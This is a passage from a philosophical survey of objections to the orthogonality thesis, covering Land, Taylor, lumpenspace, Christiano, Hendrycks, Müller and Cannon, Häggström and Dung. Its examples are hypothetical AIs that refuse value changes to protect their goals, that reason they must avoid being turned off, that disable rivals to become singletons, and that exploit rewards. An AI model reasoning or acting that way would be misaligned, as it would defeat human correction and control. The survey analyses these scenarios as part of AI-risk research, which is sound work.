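2. To weigh the reasons is to think, and so to rely on intelligence after all.
3. To have no reasons is to refuse to think.
4. So nobody can think the matter through and still place something above intelligence.

Land applies the same reasoning to the will to think. In his view, people cannot even agree to consider the matter "without already deciding", because anyone who asks whether thinking should come first has already put it first.

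This argument is partly right, because nobody can argue against the use of reason without using it, and a person who declares a belief off limits to thought can't give a good account of why that belief is the exception. But the argument treats two kinds of trust as one. Thinking about the pill requires Gandhi to trust his present ability to reason, whereas taking it requires him to trust a future mind to act well, even though its goals may differ from his. A judge can think carefully about whether to hand a case to a more brilliant colleague and decide against it because she suspects that the colleague has taken a bribe. She has recognized that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and she has worked this out without contradicting herself or placing anything above intelligence in her reasoning. Thinking about a question also doesn't commit anyone to putting thought above everything else,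 since a woman who thinks hard about whether to leave university and look after her father may conclude that she should.

It also matters what "the right thing" means. If there is a fact about what is right, and greater intelligence makes a mind more likely both to discover it and to act on it, then someone who wants to do right has a good reason to take the pill. Land would need to establish both that such a fact exists and that intelligence has these effects. If what is right depends instead on what an agent values, the enhanced Gandhi would only be better at finding out what is right according to the values he has after taking the pill.

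Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, read an archived copy of "Will-to-Think" and objected that Land had left out most of Gandhi's options and seemed not to have thought of them. Gandhi could look for other ways of becoming more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first study metaethics, which asks what values are and whether moral claims can be true, to better understand what "preserving values" means. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to lead to correct philosophical conclusions, and only then start thinking about his values.

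Taylor answered that the pill is unrealistic anyway and that Wei Dai's alternatives involve a lot of thinking, which will change Gandhi's values in practice. Wei Dai did not accept that thinking must change someone's values. He pointed out that some people study metaethics, decide that there are no moral facts and conclude that they should keep their current values. He thought these people were overconfident, but took their example to show that nobody knows whether correct thinking about ethics leads people to change their values.

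Taylor is right that Wei Dai's Gandhi also has a will to think, in a modest sense. He wants to be wiser and accepts some risk. But unlike Land's Gandhi, he keeps the ability to stop along the way and compare where he is with where he started. This protects him, though not completely, because each small change may seem acceptable to a Gandhi who has been through the earlier ones, and the final result might still appal the original Gandhi.

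### Taylor's partial defence

Taylor calls "Will-to-Think" probably Land's best essay against orthogonality, and says she would be inclined to take his pill because the values people now have are too sketchy to be worth freezing. She asks which arrangements of stars "into computronium" (matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible) "are preferred by a rabbit". The rabbit has no preference, because it cannot represent the question. People are in a similar position about much of what a superintelligence could do. Someone can value her family without having decided whether a million simulated copies of it would be a million times as good. To form a view, she would have to think about it, and doing so would probably change her idea of what she values.

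This is a good objection to anyone who speaks as though humanity had a finished list of values that engineers need only copy into a machine. It also fits ordinary experience, since few adults wish they could have fixed their goals permanently at the age of ten. But working out what a value implies is different from giving it up. A girl who cares about fairness may spend forty years learning what it requires, reject much of what she used to believe about it, and still care about it. Taylor says that the will to think is compatible with other values, such as wanting friends, as long as they motivate thinking too. Land needs the stronger conclusion that thinking displaces those other values.

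Some of Land's readers argue for this conclusion by induction, pointing out that curiosity increases with intelligence from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. The pattern roughly holds, but every animal in the series evolved, and curiosity is useful to animals that survive by learning, so the pattern may show only what natural selection favoured. It also doesn't continue in any obvious way among human beings, since John von Neumann, by most accounts one of the quickest minds of the twentieth century, was also very fond of parties, rich food and fast cars.

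Taylor also draws on a result by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if an agent's preferences meet a few conditions of consistency, we can describe its choices by giving each outcome a number, called its utility. The agent always chooses the gamble with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The conditions do not determine which outcomes get high numbers. A paperclip maximiser that satisfied them would already think a great deal, and a little more reflection would not change its behaviour much. Taylor finds it hard to rule out such optimisers. She thinks Land defeats the less technical versions of orthogonality, in which intelligence should serve the values human beings already have. But she doesn't find "Stupid Monsters" a strong argument against the theoretical possibility of a paperclip maximiser, although she suspects that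 deliberately building a stable one would be very hard. Her own position, the obliqueness thesis, is that goals change as intelligence grows but do not all converge on one point.

### Needing Pythia and wanting Pythia

"Will-to-Think" ends with an argument meant to persuade even people who care about something other than thought. Land reasons that a superior mind would be better at solving whatever problem they have, so whatever they want, they should first want that mind. "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia," he writes. "Thus, what we really want, is Pythia."

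In his lecture for Triple Ampersand, Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen in order to write, but what he wants is to write. Land first uses "want" for a person's goal, then for a step needed to reach it, and finally treats that step as the real goal. Negarestani finds the same slip in Land's use of the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described how indirect methods of production can yield more. A fisherman who stops fishing for a week to weave a net may catch more fish afterwards, but the net is still for catching fish, however long it takes to weave. The objection defeats the inference as Land states it. Land's opponents can accept the objection and still agree, as most of them do, that a superintelligence would be enormously useful.

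More broadly, Negarestani charges that Land's position "immunizes itself against reasons". If a critic says something matters more than intelligence, Land can reply that she has stopped thinking, and if she offers an argument, he can say that by arguing she has accepted the supremacy of thought. Neither reply depends on what her argument was. On Negarestani's account, Land treats objections as symptoms, of panic for example, and so never has to answer them on their merits.

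The charge is somewhat unfair to "Will-to-Think", which does offer an argument, and one with identifiable mistakes. But it does apply to what people would have to accept under that argument. By Land's own description, nobody can assess the enhanced Gandhi's new values without taking the pill, so the unenhanced must trust conclusions they cannot check. For Negarestani, a system that people can only admire, fear or obey is "not a partner in reason" but a sovereign.

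Negarestani also believes, more firmly than most safety researchers do, that a rational mind must revise its commitments. In his view, committing to something means taking on its consequences and changing one's mind if they turn out to be unacceptable. He denies that greater power or speed shows a revision to be an improvement. Instead, he holds that a mind must answer others' criticism of its revisions and remain open to correction. This is an account of how a mind *ought* to think, and a paperclip maximiser could ignore it without becoming any less capable.

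### A mind that values only curiosity

If Land is right about where reflection leads, a superintelligence would end up caring only about understanding more. Elon Musk proposed building something similar when he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. He said the safest course was to make an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He reasoned that a machine trying to understand the universe would leave humanity alone, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

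Scott Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A machine might find human happiness interesting for a while, learn all it could and move on to something else. Leaving people in peace is also not obviously an efficient way to study them, since the machine could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and simulate the rest. Musk's argument gives the machine a reason to prefer people to empty rock, but it could make other things out of the same matter, and some of them might be more interesting than people.

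xAI kept understanding the universe as its mission, and continued to describe its Grok models as truth-seeking. Curiosity did not become its method of keeping them safe, however. The risk management framework that the company published in August 2025 relies on measures familiar from other laboratories, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users ask for and testing whether the models lie. Musk's idea has therefore never had a real trial, and it would be hard to arrange one, since engineers do not know how to make a powerful system value curiosity above everything else, any more than they know how to make it value human welfare.

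Land can accept Alexander's criticism, because he never claimed that a mind devoted to thought would spare anyone. But the criticism does show that such a mind would have a final goal like any other, and one just as odd from a human point of view as making paperclips. It would also have the same motive to protect that goal, so it would refuse a pill that would make it kind but incurious.

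## Whether competition removes arbitrary goals

Even if a machine has no reason to give up its goal of making paperclips, it might lose to a machine that never had that goal. Arbitrary goals might then disappear along with the systems that have them, without any system changing its goals. Land's account of where values come from requires some process that turns means into ends, and competition between AI systems could be that process.

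The fullest version of this argument comes from a pseudonymous blogger who admires Land. lumpenspace (2026), in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post on LessWrong, gives up much of what other critics try to defend. He accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. He also accepts that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, and he promises no kindness to human beings. He denies only that we should expect a machine that reflects on itself, and repeatedly improves itself, to stay bound to a crude goal it happened to pick up in training. His argument runs roughly:

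1. As a machine becomes more intelligent, it goes through ontology shifts, which are changes in the basic categories in which it describes the world and states its goals.
2. Keeping a crude goal through these shifts uses up resources.
3. A machine that values intelligence itself avoids most of this cost.
4. Over a long competition, even a small cost is decisive.
5. So the winners will tend to be machines that value intelligence itself.

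### The price of wanting paperclips

A paperclip is a piece of bent wire, and people understand the concept well enough for everyday use. A machine that describes the world in terms of quantum fields, or of something nobody has discovered yet, would have to keep working out which patterns count as paperclips. lumpenspace argues that a machine without this burden would have an advantage, not that the task is impossible.

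He argues that a successful paperclip maximiser must do five things. It must learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else, and keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding shifts. It must still want paperclips after it discovers that the goal was an accident of training. It must refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and it must defend itself against rivals that pursue general ability directly.

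Not all of these put the machine at a disadvantage. Its rival also has to learn science and defend itself. Discovering that its goal began as an accident doesn't hold the machine back unless it minds, and one commenter on the post said that people can know evolution gave them their values and still care about them. The remaining disadvantages are the work of translating the goal and any improvements the machine turns down because they would change its goal.

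The rival must also translate its goal into something specific, because "more intelligence" isn't much more precise than "more paperclips". Another commenter pointed out that a mind can grow in endlessly many directions, just as there are always more branches of mathematics to explore. A machine that values intelligence must decide whether proving theorems faster counts for more than understanding other minds, and whether a second copy of itself is more intelligence or the same intelligence twice. Only the difference in the resources the two machines use for this translation affects the competition, and lumpenspace does not estimate it.

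### How a small cost adds up

A small growth disadvantage would be ruinous in a long enough competition. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a rival machine start with equal resources, but keeping its goal lowers the paperclip maximiser's growth rate by one percentage point per period. If growth is continuous, the rival will be e<sup>0.01t</sup> times as large after t periods. It will be about 2.7 times as large after 100 periods and about 148 times as large after 500, when the paperclip maximiser will own less than 1% of their combined resources.

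The result depends heavily on the kind of loss. The table compares four kinds, assuming that both machines would otherwise grow by 5% per period. The numbers are invented.

| Cost to the paperclip maximiser | Size of the rival after 500 periods, relative to the maximiser |
|---|---|
| 1% of its current resources, every period | 148 times |
| 1% of its current resources, for the first 50 periods only | 1.65 times |
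| A fixed amount every period, equal to 1% of its starting resources | 1.25 times |
| None | Equal |

lumpenspace needs a cost that goes on indefinitely and grows in step with the machine. Translation doesn't obviously behave like that. Once a machine has worked out what a paperclip is in the new physics, it can send the answer to every computer and factory it owns, so the work need not double when the machine doubles in size. The shifts may also come to an end, if there is a final physics to discover. Refused improvements are a better candidate. A machine that turns down a faster design loses a share of everything the design would have produced, and the loss grows as the machine does. But this applies only to improvements that the machine cannot have without giving up its goal, and lumpenspace gives no example of one.

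### Copying the rival

The paperclip maximiser could avoid falling behind by copying its rival. If the rival spends nine tenths of its resources on research and the rest on defence, the maximiser can do the same and make no paperclips until the competition ends. If copying takes no extra resources, the two machines grow at the same rate and neither displaces the other. Competition selects machines by their behaviour, so it cannot favour one of two machines that behave identically for different reasons.

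Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave this idea its usual form, though with the roles reversed. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked whether people could compete on equal terms with AI systems that have alien goals. The name comes from proofs that the second player in games such as Hex cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Christiano imagines that such AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each a match for the AI at gaining influence. Since nothing would then favour the AI over any one group, all 100 parties could expect equal shares, and people would have 99% of the influence over the future.

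This assumes that a group of people can match any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. Christiano uses this as a premise for other arguments and does not claim to have proved it. The same assumption protects a paperclip maximiser against Land's machine, but only under certain conditions.

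First, the two must start with similar resources. A machine that starts with a tenth of its rival's resources and grows at the same rate will stay at a tenth.

The maximiser must also be able to understand its rival's strategy. Wei Dai objected to Christiano that people might fail to copy an AI's strategy because it was too complex or subtle for them. Two machines of equal intelligence would not have this problem, unless valuing intelligence for its own sake leads to discoveries that a more practical mind would miss. lumpenspace suggests something like this when he says that competition also tests how well a machine's motives equip it for surprises that nobody could plan for. Number theory, for example, seemed useless for centuries before cryptographers needed it. But a paperclip maximiser can learn from such cases to fund research with no obvious use, as governments and some companies already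 do.

To survive competition, a goal must also allow delay. A machine whose goal is to have made as many paperclips as possible by the end of time loses nothing by postponing production, but one whose goal is to make paperclips this year must spend resources that its rival invests. Humans are vulnerable here because many of them care more about the next few decades than about the distant future. Wei Dai pressed Christiano on this point too.

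Finally, the goal must not make the machine easier to threaten. In his post, Christiano considers AI systems that gain an advantage by threatening to kill people. Such threats would work badly against an opponent that didn't care who lived. Threats to destroy paperclips would also work badly against a paperclip maximiser that had not yet made any, because it would have few to lose.

Where these conditions hold, lumpenspace's conclusion does not follow. He anticipates part of this reply and grants that a machine can pursue science and computing power "for now" without valuing them for their own sake. He answers that competition also tests whether a machine's motives survive reflection and repeated changes in how it models the world. But this only restates the claim he needs to prove, that keeping the odd goal puts a machine at a disadvantage.

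The reply is awkward for defenders of orthogonality, however. If the competition never ended, it might never be safe to start making paperclips, and the maximiser would go on thinking and expanding forever. Land would then be right about nearly everything the machine did, despite being wrong about its goal. The difference would show only if the machine ran out of rivals, or approached the end of the universe with time left to turn its saved resources into paperclips.

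### Winning once

An agent with a crude goal could avoid losing a long competition by ending it early. A paperclip maximiser that got far enough ahead could disable every rival and become a singleton, a possibility lumpenspace calls "the real crux". If the maximiser in the growth example starts with ten times its rival's resources and loses 1% per period, the rival needs about 230 periods to catch up. Selection favours the rival throughout, but the maximiser could still shut it down in period 20.

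lumpenspace replies that being a singleton is "not a retirement plan". A machine that ruled the solar system would have to repair itself, watch for new threats, and stop its own descendants from turning against it. All of this takes intelligence, so in his view the pressure to become more intelligent continues after the last rival has gone.

He is probably right that ruling is difficult, but a singleton could handle the difficulty by using intelligence as a means to its existing goal, as the paperclip maximiser did during the race. The goal would change only if something inside the singleton replaced it. Lumpenspace argued from history that this would happen, in reply to a commenter who suggested that becoming a singleton might not be very hard. He coined "Lonelyton" for an order with a single top-level authority, and gave as examples Rome, the Aztec Empire, Calvin's Geneva and the British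 Empire, none of which escaped selection. On his account, such an order either keeps becoming more intelligent or decays until its parts compete.

The examples are weak evidence because all of these powers had outsiders to deal with. The Aztec Empire fell to Spaniards and their local allies, and two world wars against rival powers did much to exhaust the British Empire. Empires also had to hand power to people who had never agreed with their founders. A machine, by contrast, could copy itself exactly and check the copies for errors. If each of three stored copies had an independent one in a million chance of corruption in a given period, the chance that two or more were corrupted in the same period would be about three in a trillion. lumpenspace can reply that a neural network's goals are spread through a messy system that changes as it learns, rather than written in a line of text that a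 machine could store and check, and that error-checking does not prevent that kind of change. Whether a singleton could keep its goal fixed is an engineering question that nobody can answer yet.

### Which claim the argument refutes

The post is titled as a refutation of strong orthogonality, but several commenters thought it addressed a different claim. In Yudkowsky's version, the strong thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of minds could build. It can be true even if paperclip maximisers always lose to competitors, just as an engineer can know how to build a steam car that nobody will buy. One commenter said it was trivially false that competition would produce every goal equally often, but that the thesis had never implied this.

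lumpenspace replied that a thesis restricted to a universe without competitors was not the one people actually use. He has some support. In an informal poll that came up in the discussion, 14 of 16 people thought the orthogonality thesis implied that intelligence and goals had no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Sixteen answers prove little about what researchers believe, but *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar complaint. That essay accuses writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim that odd minds are possible and then relying on the much bolder claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, which makes hostile AI look more likely than the argument warrants. Anyone who cites the orthogonality thesis as a forecast is open to this criticism.

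Other commenters complained that lumpenspace was attacking a view nobody held. Safety researchers have long said that it is hard to keep a goal stable while a machine improves itself, and many of them see this as a central reason to worry. lumpenspace answered that he knew this, and wondered why they forgot the difficulty when the goal was bad.

People who want a machine to care about human welfare need that goal, or something very close to it, to survive every change, but the danger does not depend on any particular bad goal surviving. A machine that starts out wanting paperclips and ends up wanting staples, or something that no human language has a word for, is no safer for people. So goals may well be unstable, as lumpenspace says, without drifting towards intelligence in particular.

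### Students and ants

One commenter doubted that an ontology shift, meaning a new picture of the world, changes goals much. Physics students learn that the world is nothing like what they had imagined, but a course in quantum mechanics doesn't usually change their taste in art or make them stop having sex. lumpenspace asked in return whether a university course makes students orders of magnitude more intelligent. The commenter replied that this changed the argument, since goals would then change because of the huge increase in intelligence, not because of the ontology shift.

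Another participant pointed out that losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. This is fairly consistent with the quantum mechanics example, since someone who learns quantum mechanics still believes that paintings and lovers exist, but someone who becomes an atheist no longer believes in the being they wanted to serve. Whether an ontology shift disturbs a goal therefore depends on whether the goal refers to something the new picture leaves out, and at least some odd goals should survive.

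Another objection is that even if competition removes arbitrary goals, intelligence does not replace them. lumpenspace argues that a claw helps an animal in one kind of environment, whereas intelligence helps in all of them. A commenter replied that ants are enormously successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings, not because they are clever. Software can copy itself using almost no resources and can adopt useful techniques from its competitors. Competition might then favour vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs over a few brilliant ones.

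lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the universe, and that if they were, people could change their environment faster than they could adapt. People do destroy ant colonies easily enough, but they have never come close to eliminating ants, and they find even a single invasive species hard to get rid of.

Another critic in the discussion put the point in terms of energy. Thinking uses energy, so competition should select against any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much as it uses. Greater intelligence has sometimes opened up new sources of energy, as when people learned to burn coal, but if the sources eventually run out, the most competitive thing may be a dim, efficient machine that copies itself across space and consumes whatever it finds. Others answered that intelligence obtains energy as well as using it, and that the most thoughtful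 species on Earth now controls most of the planet's resources. lumpenspace added that an intelligent machine needs to be able to think hard when necessary, but doesn't need to do so all the time. That partly answers the objection, but an idle capacity still takes resources to build and maintain. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and Bostrom's sea squirt example shows that selection can favour getting rid of brain tissue that an animal no longer needs.

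### The same premise, and a warning

Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, started from a similar premise three years before lumpenspace's post but drew a very different practical conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that evolution by natural selection occurs wherever things, living or not, vary, pass on their features, and differ in how widely they spread. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies build many different models, base new ones on those that did well, and drop the rest.

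*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, restates the argument and explains what such selection favours. It calls a trait selfish if the trait expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of people, whether or not the system intends this. For example, an AI might help engineers build a more intelligent successor that is harder to understand. The engineers would be pleased with the result but would have lost some of their control. A company that refused to use such systems might lose business to one that accepted them. After many such choices, AI systems could be so embedded in society that people could not reverse their influence.

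Hendrycks's argument avoids the main weakness in lumpenspace's. It concerns behaviour, so it applies whether the systems that spread seek influence for its own sake or to make paperclips. A machine that copied a selfish rival would also behave selfishly. But Hendrycks has to explain why selection would favour selfish behaviour while people are still choosing which systems to keep, since human selection can also favour friendliness, as it has in most dogs. He answers that competition between companies and between armies limits how carefully anyone can choose. This is plausible, but it depends on how well those companies and armies cooperate.

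lumpenspace does not dispute the danger. When a commenter warned that a self-aware AI might come to value itself above human beings, he replied that he had never claimed peaceful coexistence was likely. He differs from Hendrycks mainly in what he thinks would be worth having. In the comments, he describes paperclips as "dead residue" and the growth of intelligence as the only known process that can create new value. Hendrycks wants people to restrain the competition before it removes them from control. A reader who cares about human survival and finds the selection argument convincing has good reason to agree with Hendrycks.

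### What would count as evidence

lumpenspace says he would reconsider if increasingly capable models kept their exact training goals through major ontology shifts, or if self-modifying machines protected the arbitrary goals they started with. He would also reconsider if thinking hard did not usually unsettle narrow goals, or if agents with rigid aims regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments. He adds that his view would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a crude goal before selection had time to work, though by then it would be too late to use that evidence.

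Some of these observations would be weaker evidence than he suggests. If models lost their training goals and acquired a jumble of new ones, that would count against fixed goals without supporting Land. If agents that pursued intelligence won, they might have won because of their behavior, which agents with other goals could copy. Measuring the preferences of today's language models won't settle the matter either, since the argument is about what happens after many rounds of self-improvement and competition.

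A better test would isolate the effect of an odd goal. Researchers could train pairs of agents with the same design and starting resources in a simulated world where agents can use resources to improve their own abilities. One agent in each pair would be rewarded for becoming more capable, and the other for how many of some useless object it had at the end. The researchers would repeatedly change the categories the agents use to perceive the world, and see whether the second agent fell behind. The result would support lumpenspace if the gap persisted after the second agent had learned to imitate the first, and widened in proportion to the second agent's size. If the gap closed, or stayed at a fixed amount while both agents grew, competition alone would not be enough to eliminate the odd goal.

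## More exact versions of the objection

A person can think the safety argument gets intelligence wrong without sharing Land's politics or wanting AI to arrive sooner. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that safety researchers use "intelligence" in two senses and that their argument needs both. Jessica Taylor, who partly defends Land's thought experiment about Gandhi's pill, argues that real minds do not divide neatly into a part that thinks and a part that holds goals.

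### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, reconstruct the safety argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out the human species.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities raised to a higher level. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An argument that changes a word's meaning partway through is invalid even if its premises are true.

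Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. They think the second premise becomes doubtful if both premises are about general intelligence. People have general intelligence, and they sometimes reconsider their goals on ethical grounds and act on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal, and a superior mind should be able to do the same.

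If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous enough. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human but isn't a threat to anyone, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to discover that electricity, money and its opponents' psychology affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. In their comparison, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

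Müller and Cannon think a machine that can widen its frame like a general has more than instrumental intelligence. They imagine a vastly improved "AlphaGo+++". Safety researchers expect it to work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon write that the line between what it would and wouldn't work out "seems to be arbitrary".

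### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered two months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can, and that it would act on any new goals it adopted. But he denies that reflection would usually lead to new goals, because a paperclip maximiser would judge any alternative by how many paperclips would result.

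Häggström gives one case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and makes it an offer. If the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as large as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. (A machine whose decision theory rules out giving in to blackmail might refuse.) Even here, all its reasoning serves its original goal of maximising paperclips. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

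He answers the charge that the line is arbitrary by separating the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent mind can consider more statements but is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether AlphaGo+++ would conclude that killing everyone has negative utility depends on what "utility" means. If it means games of Go won, the statement is false, and the machine will reject it because it is intelligent. If it means pleasure minus pain, the machine can accept the statement and carry on, since pleasure isn't part of its goal. The machine thinks about electricity because electricity helps it win, so the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary separates what bears on its goal from what doesn't.

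When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one of them wrote that, on their interpretation of the orthogonality thesis, an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better. A commenter answered that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. The commenter is right about Bostrom's thesis, which doesn't limit what a mind can think about. If a mind can think about ethics as well as anyone and still want paperclips, both premises can be about general intelligence, and the argument doesn't switch between two senses of the word. Müller and Cannon can still doubt the second premise because people revise their goals, but the argument would remain valid.

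The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers two explanations of why people revise their goals when a machine might not. One is that people's final goals are really basic drives, such as the need to breathe or eat, which they don't revise by reasoning. The other is that people and machines are very different, so reflection might change people's goals but not a machine's. The first explanation is only partly convincing, because hunger strikers overrule their hunger for a cause. A machine with a single final goal, however, would have no other cause for which to overrule it.

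The safety argument also works with a weaker second premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states it as the claim that being very capable doesn't guarantee that a system has any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If most possible goals also make power useful, nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing such a system, that it won't seek power. This establishes a risk, which is all the argument is meant to do. To answer it, Müller and Cannon would have to show that general intelligence makes bad goals unlikely, and they don't try to. In their conclusion, they say that they may have made a mistake, that the risk deserves study, and that a purely instrumental AI could do very great damage.

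### Whether some abilities require some goals

According to Dung, a successful objection would have to show that a mind cannot have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. He discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sense without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung answers that this concerns moral understanding, whereas orthogonality concerns motives, and that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring what it ought to do.

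*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes closer to what Dung asks for. It rejects the separation of intelligence from values because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This explains well why a bat is much better at locating moths than at arithmetic. But engineers choose what a machine learns to do, and they can reward it for things unrelated to its survival.

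In reinforcement learning, which is used to train many AI systems, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward that engineers specify. Dung points out that engineers can train a sophisticated system on almost any reward, including the score in a video game. Some systems have found very skillful ways to collect points by moving in circles forever. He takes this as some reason to think that goals and abilities are independent in current AI.

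He admits that a system learns little if rewards come too rarely, and that nobody knows whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A paperclip maximiser that began knowing nothing, and received a reward only when a paperclip appeared in the real world, might go centuries without earning one. Engineers would have to teach it a great deal by other means first, and that teaching might give it other goals. So a paperclip maximiser may be possible but unlikely to result from any method that people would use.

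### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor published "The Obliqueness Thesis" on LessWrong in September 2024. The title is a play on the geometry of Bostrom's graph. If intelligence and goals are at right angles, a mind can move any distance along one axis without moving along the other. The opposite extreme is a diagonal, on which more intelligence brings every mind closer to the same goals. Taylor uses the diagonal to represent Land's view, although he never stated it so exactly. She thinks the actual relationship is oblique, meaning that goals change with intelligence but do not all converge.

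Taylor mainly criticizes the strong thesis, which holds that an odd goal does not in itself make a mind harder to build. She begins with the limits of real minds. Defenders of orthogonality often appeal to ideal agents. *General purpose intelligence*, for example, observes that AIXI, a mathematical description of such an agent, works with any goal. But no computer could run AIXI. In Taylor's view, such examples fail to address the question because they assume an extreme level of intelligence from the start, when the thesis is supposed to hold at every level.

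Minds with limited computing power use shortcuts, and their preferences are often inconsistent. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap he likes. He swaps his tea for cocoa, the cocoa for coffee and the coffee for tea, and ends up with what he started with and three pence less. A dealer could repeat this until the man had no money left. A more intelligent agent would notice the problem and make its preferences consistent. Values therefore tend to become more consistent as intelligence increases, so the two are not independent.

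That is true, but it constrains the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content. The man could escape the dealer by ranking the three drinks in any order, and wanting as many paperclips as possible is perfectly consistent. Taylor's argument counts against the view that a superintelligence could keep thoroughly muddled preferences, but the usual safety argument involves a machine with clear ones.

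### Beliefs that never settle

Taylor's next argument draws on logical induction, a method that MIRI researchers published in 2016 for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which simple programs buy and sell bets on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. The price of a bet serves as the statement's probability.

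Suppose a bet that pays one dollar if a certain statement is true costs 70 cents, and a bet that pays one dollar if it is false costs 60 cents. A trader can sell both for $1.30 and must pay out exactly one dollar, so she makes 30 cents whatever happens. Traders will keep doing this until the two prices add up to a dollar. The prices might then be 70 and 30 cents, or 45 and 55. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and for these the final price depends partly on how the market was set up. No general method can pick out all such statements in advance.

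More thinking therefore predictably makes these beliefs more consistent, but does not determine what they end up being. Taylor suspects that values behave the same way. If the market's language included a symbol for how good an outcome is, its judgements of goodness would also change as it computed, and the system would have no separate goal that stayed fixed.

An engineer could answer that she can write the goal down separately and use the market only for facts. Taylor replies that designs that separate goals from facts this simply tend to break down. A system that searches through enormous numbers of programs may find one that is a better agent than the system itself, has its own aims and takes over. This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful machine would keep the goal its engineers wrote down, but not a reason to think it would be safe.

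### The same choice from different beliefs

Taylor also argues that nobody can separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its choices. Suppose a farmer thinks a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. Planting rice pays her 6 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, while planting millet pays nothing in a wet summer and 4 in a dry one. A second farmer with the same options thinks a wet summer is twice as likely as a dry one, but cares only half as much about what she gets in a wet summer. Both farmers would plant rice, so their choice doesn't show which beliefs and values each of them has.

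| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Action A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Action B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Second farmer: probability | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Action A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Action B | 0 | 4 | 4/3 |

Both farmers plant rice, and for both of them rice is exactly one and a half times as good as millet. The same trick works for any number of possible worlds. Multiply the probability P of each world w by a positive number f, and divide the value U of every action a in that world by the same number. The two changes cancel, except for a constant Z that makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

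Σ (P(w) f(w) / Z) × (U(a,w) / f(w)) = (1/Z) × Σ P(w) U(a,w)

For the farmers, Z is 1.5. Evidence doesn't distinguish them either. If both hear a forecast that is three times as likely before a wet summer as before a dry one, rice becomes 4.5 times as good as millet for both.

Intelligence affects what a mind believes, so beliefs aren't orthogonal to it. Taylor reasons that if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, values probably aren't orthogonal to intelligence either. She adds that Yudkowsky relies on the same interchange in his example of aliens who pay for paperclips, where a human who is given a strange belief behaves as if he had a strange goal.

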